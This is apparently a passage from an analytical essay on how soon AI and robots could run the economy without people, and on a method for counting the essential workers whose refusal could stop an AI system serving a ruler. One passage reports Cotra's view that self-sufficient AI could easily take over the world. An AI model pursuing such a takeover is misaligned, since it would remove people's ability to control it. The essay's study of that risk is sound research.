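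Many economists doubt that growth could be so fast. They argue that even if labor were not scarce, robot factories would drive up the prices of energy and raw materials, and shortages of land and capital would hold growth back. Binder accepts that energy would slow growth but not that minerals would. Mining is only about 1% of output, so ore could become several times more expensive without slowing growth much.

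The statistics are a weaker point because they measure inputs in dollars. The mirrors that Zeiss makes for ASML's lithography machines cost very little compared with the whole economy, yet no one else can supply them. An input-output table can show how much the chip industry spends on machinery but not whether a fab can run without a particular supplier. Vitamin parts, the ones a self-replicating system cannot make for itself, almost disappear in such a table.

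Binder argues that workers can move to the tasks machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could all do that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. He is probably right about growth if the remaining task is easy to learn, but a former lawyer would need a long time to learn to service lithography machines.

If people still do one task in 20 and production stops without it, they could stop an economy 20 times larger than today's. But a ruler who didn't want growth could keep today's output with only a twentieth of the workforce, chosen for loyalty. The workers' leverage would therefore depend on how much the ruler wants to produce and how many people can learn the job.

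### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Binder doesn't forecast when AI will be able to do all this, but says current systems are not close. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

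Part of the disagreement is about whether today's robots lack good bodies or good brains. Cotra leans towards brains, which she thinks self-driving cars also lacked. If she is right, better AI could put existing robots to work almost at once. Lee thinks the body is also far behind. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it, whereas dancing looks harder but is mostly a matter of physics. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they have no data to train an AI on. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could use other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar.

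Binder supports Cotra here. For decades people have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. This is good evidence that crude hands can do a lot when a capable mind controls them, but weaker evidence that they can work in tight spaces, such as the densely cabled racks that Meta's data center robots can't handle.

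Lee's other main worry is repair. A human body can work for decades with food and rest, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. His example is Starship, whose small delivery robots he had reported on six years earlier. They already worked well and needed no breakthrough, and he expected them to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects this is because of the cost of making them reliable, the human labor of maintaining them, and thin profits.

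On Binder's figures, the cost of repairs can determine whether a robot saves money. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But if a motor in its elbow fails after a week, as in one of Lee's examples, the robot has saved only about $5,000. If it keeps failing that often and each repair costs more than $5,000, the owner loses money by using it. Binder could answer that a robot that lasts a tenth as long is in effect ten times as expensive, but that robots are such a small part of total output that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly affect growth. That answer assumes that other robots can do the repairs.

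Lee and Cotra disagree less about the speed of manufacturing than their forecasts suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. He said that costs become quite predictable once large-scale manufacturing starts, but that repair is a separate problem. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, yearly doubling would produce 100 million in about 13 years and a billion in about 17, both within Lee's range. Their main disagreement is whether the trend has already begun with the robots on sale now.

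Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last 1% of tasks. Lee expects companies to keep using cheap specialized machines, such as robot arms bolted to a factory floor, and to pay a person to put the box of parts next to them. Automating 95% to 99% of a job this way is profitable, and the rest may not be worth automating. He recalled that Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99% of situations ten years earlier, but it proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will do the last tasks. She compares this to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because their training was broad.

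Lee's examples are an imperfect guide to factories, because delivery robots and driverless taxis have to deal with pedestrians and city regulators, while a fab is a closed building whose owner can rearrange it. Cotra similarly doubts, in Planned Obsolescence, that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. She expects AI companies to buy or build any slow part of their supply chain. That seems optimistic for ASML or Zeiss, because an American AI company can't simply buy them or easily copy their knowledge.

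Cotra and Lee differ widely on how many human workers would still be needed. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of humans. Lee disagreed because jobs such as climbing telephone poles or pulling fiber through crawl spaces exist in so many places. He said he had no exact figure but guessed that a society run on AI-directed labor would need tens of millions of workers. He also guessed that such a society could arrive a decade or more before full self-sufficiency.

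Another path needs no humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves, and she finds it hard to show that this is very unlikely. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find something that works, but he thinks it might take decades. He said people have built airplanes that outdo birds in some ways but still can't build a bird that lands on a branch.

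### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which usually falls as production grows, but if not, engineers are missing something basic. She would also track the number of humanoid robots and progress in general-purpose robot control, and would make her forecast later if that progress stalled.

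Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, and above all their cost and ease of repair. A rapid increase in their number would be a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots were not very good, since owners could redesign equipment around clumsy hands. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people will keep an essential role. Cotra would count any kind of automation, not just humanoids, and she wants someone to map the physical work at TSMC and in power generation to see how much machines already do. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed today.

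### Cotra's dates for research and production

In Cotra's ten-year forecast, AI automates AI research before it automates production. In Planned Obsolescence she expects AI research to reach adequacy, the point at which AI alone makes some progress, within a couple of years of 2026, if it has not done so already. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more, which would put supremacy at about 2031. She thinks automating production would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

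Her median date for self-sufficiency is early 2036 at the latest, so she allows roughly five years for production to follow research. Given the history of chipmaking, this is the hardest part of her forecast to accept. TSMC took about four years to bring one Arizona fab into production, with experienced staff and the full support of its suppliers. AI that is much better than people at engineering might be faster, but it would depend on equipment that other companies build slowly and in small numbers. Davidson and Hadshar's annual doubling has the same weakness, because one machine that is slow to build can delay the whole copy.

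Cotra expects production supremacy to come later still, well after the first barely self-sufficient AI. At that point, people would only get in the way of any goal that depends on physical results, and she believes AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to. A ruler could stop depending on engineers before either milestone, since he would have some loyal people to do what machines couldn't.

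### Ten million robots

Suppose that manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. After *n* years, the total they have built is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

This reaches 10 million after almost exactly ten years. Whether 10 million robots are then at work depends on how long each one lasts.

| Year | Built that year | Built in total | Still working if each lasts one year |
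|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 160,000 | 310,000 | 160,000 |
| 10 | 5.1 million | 10.2 million | 5.1 million |
| 11 | 10.2 million | 20.5 million | 10.2 million |

A one-year robot life delays reaching a working fleet of 10 million by only one year, because most robots are new during a period of fast growth. If robots lasted only a week, manufacturers would need to build 520 million a year to keep 10 million working, more than five times the number of motor vehicles the world makes, and it would take nearly 17 years to get there.

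Once a fleet of robots stops growing, their lifespan determines how many new ones it needs each year. Maintaining a fleet of 10 million takes a million new robots a year if they last ten years, and 10 million if they last one. Short lifespans also make self-replication harder. To double in a year, a fleet has to build about 1.1 new robots for each existing one if they last ten years, and two if they last one.

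### Humanoid robots in 2026

Production has already passed the starting point of this example. About 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from about 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) attributes the count to the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Another firm, Counterpoint Research, counted more than 22,000 in the same six months, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. Differing definitions may explain some of the gap. Particle News' *Omdia Names Agibot No. 1 in 2025 Humanoid Robot Shipments* notes that such figures sometimes mix demonstration robots with those that customers have bought.

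Forecasters have underestimated humanoid robot shipments. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (July 2024) predicted 38,000 in 2030, but Omdia's estimate for 2025 was already about 13,000. Smart Analytics Global projects 60,000 for 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 for 2030.

If the industry builds 60,000 robots in 2026 and doubles its output every year, the total will pass 10 million in 2033. If output grows by about 70% a year, as the 2030 projection implies, the total will pass 10 million around the end of 2034. Both dates are within Cotra's ten years. The number of robots therefore looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2024, and by Lee's own test, the growth should move him somewhat towards her view.

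Shipment figures don't measure how much useful work the robots do. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, but "commercial" may include reception desks and stage shows. Unitree, the second-largest maker, sells its main model mostly for research and education, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. Agibot, the largest, has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. The market researcher TrendForce said in the spring that most makers had concentrated on basic abilities such as perception and balance, and that it expected them to turn to useful work in the second half of the year (I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*).

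Prices are already low. Binder gives about $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Lee most wants to know how many hours a robot works before it breaks, who repairs it and what the repairs cost, but the market researchers' headline figures do not cover this. Factories that use humanoids every day must have some of this data, which would be better evidence about his forecast than another year of rising shipments.

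A ruler outside China who replaced workers with humanoid robots would no longer need people who could refuse him, but he would depend on China to keep selling him the machines. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids in Smart Analytics Global's count. If the robots lasted only a year, a Chinese ban on exports of new robots and spare parts would leave him without a working fleet within a year.

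## Counting the people an AI stack still needs

Nobody has counted the people who keep today's AI systems running. Cotra and Lee agreed on a rough guess of tens of millions but did not break it down. Cotra wants a map of the whole production stack behind an AI population of millions, including all the people, machines and power plants. She also wants a running count of how many of those people could die without affecting the AI.

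The number of people still needed will probably be hardest to judge when it matters most. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and people still do odd tasks throughout the stack. It may then be unclear whether anyone could replace the few people who remain.

### Why the size of the group matters

Suppose a ruler offered every essential worker $1 million a year to stay. For a million workers this would cost $1 trillion a year, more than most governments spend. For ten thousand it would cost $10 billion, which a large technology company could afford, and for 300 it would cost $300 million, less than many office buildings. A smaller workforce is also easier to vet. A security service could investigate ten thousand people one by one, but with a million, the ruler would have to rely on most of them cooperating.

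A few hundred people could even live at work. In March 2020, 37 employees of the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's power grid, moved into trailers at its two control centers to avoid catching COVID-19. They stayed for eight weeks (NYISO, *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times*, 2026). Seven of them were on duty at a time, keeping the power on for nearly 20 million people (Daily Energy Insider, *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*). They were volunteers, but a ruler could confine a similar group by force.

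The 37 people were 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. An engineer listing essential jobs would probably forget the caterers. The count includes only people who had to be on site. The control room presumably also needed other employees who kept working from home and suppliers who kept delivering food.

An assessor needs to know both how many people the ruler has to keep and how many would have to refuse together to stop him. The second number can be much smaller than the first. If the stack needs a million people but only 50 of them can do one vital job, those 50 can stop it by refusing together.

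### The procedure

1. Fix the system and the period. "The AI stack" is too vague. An assessor might ask whether one site could keep answering requests at half of today's capacity or better for a year. A fixed period also limits how far back the list has to go, because quartz that miners dig up this year won't be in a working chip for a long time.
2. List the roles at each layer, from model research down to materials. The list should describe jobs rather than employers, so that it includes contractors, the staff of suppliers, and anyone whose approval the work needs.
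3. For each role, ask what could cover it: an AI, a robot, AI-directed labor, a stand-in from another organization, or a stock of parts. Count only what is already installed, trained or in the warehouse, and record how long it would last.
4. Estimate the time to failure, *F*. This is how long the system would run after everyone in the role left, including the extra time from step 3.
5. Estimate the replacement time, *R*, which is how long the ruler would need to find or train other people.
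6. Count the people. For each essential role, find the number who could do the job and whom the ruler could reach, *n*, and the smallest number who could keep it going, *k*.

A role is essential for a period *P* if the system would fail within the period and before replacements were ready:

*F* < *P* and *F* < *R*

The number of people who would have to refuse together is

*n* − *k* + 1

If 60 people can do a job that needs only six, the work can continue after 54 of them refuse, but a 55th refusal stops it.

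The answer to step 3 can be surprising. Grid operators are hard to replace because they need months of training on software that updates tens of thousands of data points every six seconds, according to Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*. But if New York's control room had failed, two utilities, Con Edison and National Grid, would have taken over its main functions, which they rehearse every year, according to Power Magazine's *NYISO Workers Now Living at Grid Control Centers*. An assessor who looked only at the control room would have wrongly concluded that losing a few dozen people could black out the state.

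A stockpile can remove the need for a human role for years. After an undersea trial in which sealed servers rarely failed, Microsoft considered switching off any server that broke and replacing all the servers every five years, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft threw a datacenter into the ocean and it worked out splendidly*. A site run this way would hardly need repair technicians between replacements, but it would still need a supplier of new servers every fifth year.

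### A national site, worked through

Imagine a country whose ruler runs his government's AI from a single 100-megawatt site. The site has 50,000 GPUs and draws power from the national grid, with two days of backup diesel. He uses finished models and doesn't train new ones. The site counts as failed if its capacity drops below half of today's.

All headcounts and most of the times below are invented to illustrate the method. Real figures would have to come from inspecting a site. The figure for cluster engineers assumes one serious fault a week and AI agents that both diagnose and repair 61% of faults, the best rate in the SREGym tests. The agents would then leave one fault unfixed every 18 days on average, and the example assumes that each unfixed fault stops the site.

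| Role | Could do it (*n*) | Enough to carry on (*k*) | Site fails after (*F*) | Replacement takes (*R*) | Refusals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controllers | 120 | 30 | 2 days | 6 months | 91 |
| Power plant and pipeline operators | 2,000 | 400 | 2 days | 1 year | 1,601 |
| Cluster engineers | 60 | 6 | 18 days | 6 months | 55 |
| Electricians and cooling mechanics | 5,040 | 15 | 3 months | 2 years | 5,026 |
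| Power line crews | 6,000 | 1,500 | 4 months | 4 years | 4,501 |
| Makers of spare pumps, breakers and batteries | 4,000 | 500 | 2 years | Over 5 years | 3,501 |
| Gas turbine inspectors | 50 | 10 | 2½ years | Over 5 years | 41 |
| Server and cable technicians | 80 | 20 | 6 months | 1 month | Not essential |
| Chip designers and makers | 100,000 | 20,000 | 7½ years | Over 10 years | Not essential within 5 years |
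| Model researchers | 300 | 0 | Never | – | Not essential |

Only 40 of the electricians and mechanics work at the site, and the other 5,000 work elsewhere in the country. The site needs just 15, so the ruler could almost certainly find enough. An electrician at the site therefore has little power to stop the system by refusing to work, even though no novice could learn the job quickly. Server technicians have even less, because novices with earpieces could learn their work in a month, well before the site ran short of working machines.

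The ruler doesn't want new models, so the researchers are not essential. If he faced a rival state, the assessor would have to change the first step, for example by requiring the site to stay within a year of the best foreign models. Many of the 300 would then probably become essential.

The results depend on the period:

| Period | Essential roles | People who could fill them | People the ruler must keep | Smallest group that could stop the site |
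|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Grid controllers, plant and pipeline operators, cluster engineers | 2,180 | 436 | 55 cluster engineers |
| One year | Those, plus electricians, mechanics and line crews | 13,220 | 1,951 | 55 cluster engineers |
| Five years | Those, plus parts makers and turbine inspectors | 17,270 | 2,461 | 41 turbine inspectors |

The ruler needs 436 cooperative people to keep the AI stack running for a month. He can get that many with money, threats and some trailers to house them. Over five years he needs nearly six times as many, and some of them are abroad. He can arrest a cluster engineer who refuses to work, but if a foreign manufacturer's turbine inspectors refuse, he can only look for another manufacturer.

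Even 2,461 is a tiny fraction of Cotra's tens of millions. The gap is mostly because she was guessing how many people sustain the whole current AI population, whereas this site runs a single frozen system and has enough chips to outlast the period. A ruler who wanted to double his computing power every year would need the chip industry immediately, and a large part of the 100,000 people in the second-to-last row of the role table would become essential.

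To stop the site, 55 of the 60 cluster engineers who could do the job, or 92%, would have to refuse. In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, but they had a rich employer ready to hire them. Google's staff have never come close to that share. The refusals would also have to come from the same role, because the site would keep running if 55 people walked out in equal numbers from all ten roles.

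An assessor should spend more effort on the hardware failure rate than on the exact number of line crews, because the failure rate affects the count much more. The one-year count leaves out chip makers because the example loses 9% of its GPUs a year, and at that rate it would take seven and a half years to lose half of them. If each fault disabled a whole eight-GPU server, half the GPUs would be gone in about 11 months, and the one-year count would rise by 20,000 people.

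The ruler can also change the count. If he powered the site with its own gas turbines, he would no longer need the grid controllers or the line crews, and the number of people he had to keep for a year would drop from 1,951 to at most 421. If he began training loyal programmers to run the cluster today, he would have replacements ready for a walkout six months from now. Each count is therefore valid only for a walkout that starts on the day of the assessment, so Cotra's idea of tracking the number over time makes sense for a single site as well as for the world.

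### Testing the list by taking people away

The times in such a table are guesses until someone tests them. An assessor can use the methods that companies have relied on for years to find out whether their services would survive an accident. Software companies deliberately break part of a working system to discover dependencies that nobody designed, a practice they call chaos engineering.

*Chaos Engineering for People Systems* (Rensin, 2019) describes a test meant to reveal what only one person on a team knows. Rensin, then a senior engineering director at Google, picked one team member at random each week to spend a day at the office answering no work questions. A referee could call the person back if the absence caused too much harm. Rensin doesn't count vacations as a test, because responsible people prepare for them by writing handover notes.

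A harder version lasts five working days, during which a fifth of the team waits at least an hour before answering anything. Rensin warned that a team trying this for the first time would be lucky to last two days. An absence test can also take people off the list. After several rounds on one team, Rensin found that nobody noticed when he was absent, so he chose a successor and moved to other work.

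The best-documented trials are DiRT, Google's companywide disaster exercises. Kripa Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* explains that the organizers break live systems and bar key staff, experts and managers from helping. In one exercise, they simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, by taking down a data center and disconnecting the whole campus.

Some teams had moved their services from the data center to their own workstations, which became unreachable when the campus was disconnected. The outage also broke the login system unexpectedly, locking most teams out of their machines. Staff in other offices were supposed to take over on-call duty around the clock, but redirecting the alerts to them required a system that was down. A program for tracking approvals moved to another site successfully but was useless because everyone who could approve anything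 was in Mountain View, including the only people who could appoint other approvers.

In Google's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. At the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line held only 40 callers. In a simulated power cut, a data center had to buy diesel without approval from headquarters. The staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-digit bill on his own credit card.

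Google fixed many of these problems between exercises. In the most recent exercise Krishnan describes, the organizers brought down several data center clusters and offices without notice, and staff resolved most of the scenarios painlessly. This is encouraging for a ruler, since a company can reduce its dependence on particular people by practicing. But the drills took hundreds of engineers several days and caused some real outages. The drills also had experts in a command center who could always stop a test that went wrong, and no one could call those experts back after a walkout.

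Drills can also test a full restart. According to Robinson, Noonan and colleagues in *Disaster Planning*, Google regularly cuts and restores power to entire data center buildings, which keeps technicians in practice. They also recommend testing what happens when specific people are unavailable or fail to act, because response teams often rely on a few who know the organization well. At an AI site, the assessor could require everyone who has restarted the cluster before to be absent from the drill.

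A trial can only find failures that happen while it lasts. A one-day absence may reveal a missing password, but it will almost never show what happens when nobody services the cooling pumps. Even if a site runs for 30 days without its cluster engineers and nothing fails, we can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that it would fail every ten days on average. A site with that failure rate would still get through 30 days without a failure about one time in 20.

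### Logs of how often people step in

For slow failures, records of normal work are more useful than absences. An assessor can count how often people step in and estimate the share of those cases in which the system would otherwise have stopped. Suppose that engineers step in ten times a week and 1% of the interventions prevent an outage. The site then depends on them once every ten weeks on average, and its chance of running for *t* weeks without them is

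e^(−0.1 × *t*)

which is 65% for a month and less than 1% for a year.

The 1% is the hardest part to estimate. Engineers often step in because it is quicker than waiting for the software to recover, and they may record a problem as serious when it would have cleared by itself. The assessor could check this by letting a sample of minor faults run without help while an engineer stands by. Unrecorded fixes bias the estimate the other way. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organizations build software to track how researchers spend their time. Extending it to operations staff would capture some of these fixes.

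### How the count goes wrong

A count of the people an AI stack still needs can easily miss those who aren't on the payroll, such as contractors. The Afghan Air Force shows how serious this mistake can be. Task & Purpose reported that the United States spent more than $8.5 billion from 2010 on building a force that could operate independently, but that contractors did all the maintenance on its Black Hawk helicopters and C-130 transport planes. The force had enough trained pilots but too few skilled mechanics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* reported that Afghan mechanics could do only about 40% of the maintenance in 2020.

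The contractors left in the spring and summer of 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* reported that between May and June, the share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77% to 39%, and the share of AC-208 attack planes from 93% to 63%. The Taliban were advancing at the same time, so heavier use and battle damage account for some of the drop. The mechanics' absence made this worse, because crews flew the remaining aircraft harder and for longer between services.

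American advisers had told SIGAR, the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, that the Afghan air force could not sustain itself without contractors and advisers. Early in 2021, forecasters feared that no type of aircraft would last more than a few months without the contractors, with the exact time depending on spare parts, the mechanics' skill and the date of withdrawal. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021) reports that improvements had lengthened those estimates by late July. The Afghan government fell in August, so nobody learned how long the aircraft would have lasted under more stable conditions.

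American officials planned to replace the contractors partly with advice from abroad. John Sopko, who led SIGAR, doubted that this would work well for maintenance: "You've got to be there sometimes." AI-directed labor similarly pairs a remote expert with a person on site who holds the tools. Unlike the advisers, an AI could be available to every mechanic at once, at any hour. But the novices in a ruler's data center would lack the training that the Afghan mechanics had.

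An AI site also depends on outside workers who are easy to overlook. The chip vendor may diagnose faults remotely, a cooling company may service the chillers twice a year, and a cloud provider may own the login system. The assessor can find most of these people by checking a year of visitor records, remote logins and invoices. Blocking all outside connections for a week would also help, by showing what stops working without them.

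Another mistake is to count someone as cover for a job they have never done. An engineer who wrote the restart procedure five years ago, or a retired plant operator who still holds a licence, may not be ready to step in. Robinson and colleagues warn that people who don't practice emergency response lose the skill, and the lost conference call in Google's first drill suggests that a written plan is worth little until someone has used it. Con Edison and National Grid should count as cover for New York's control room because they rehearse the takeover every year. A stand-in who has never rehearsed should count as a trainee, and the estimated replacement time should include their training.

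Benchmark scores can also lead a company to undercount the cluster engineers it needs. If an agent repairs 95% of faults, as measured in a test, and one serious fault occurs each week, it will meet one it can't repair about every 20 weeks. It could probably run the system for a month without engineers, but probably not for a year. Real faults may also be harder than the ones in the test. Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear how far benchmark gains carry over to real work. An agent that repairs a test service may also lack the passwords, permissions or physical access it would need at the site. The assessor should count an AI as a replacement only for as long as it has run the system with the engineers away.

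Finally, the people who supply the numbers may want a particular answer. A chief executive may tell investors that AI runs nearly everything and tell regulators that people remain in control. Engineers may exaggerate how badly the company needs them. In Afghanistan, Sopko said, officials changed the way they rated the army whenever a problem arose, and generals kept announcing that they were about to turn the corner. An AI company that defines its own essential roles could, without lying, change the definition to get the number it wants.

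Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry, and that companies share the most sensitive figures only with auditors or a few officials. The same approach would work for a count of essential people if the auditors could choose the day of an absence test and which staff go home. But auditors at an AI company can't inspect the utility, the pipeline operator or the turbine maker, so several inspectors would have to combine their lists.

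Confidentiality also matters because a complete list would name the 55 engineers whose refusal could stop the site, and a ruler planning a coup would know whom to bribe, watch or replace. Publishing only the totals and keeping the names from the company's leaders would reduce that risk, although an executive who employs only 60 cluster engineers can probably work out which 55 they are.
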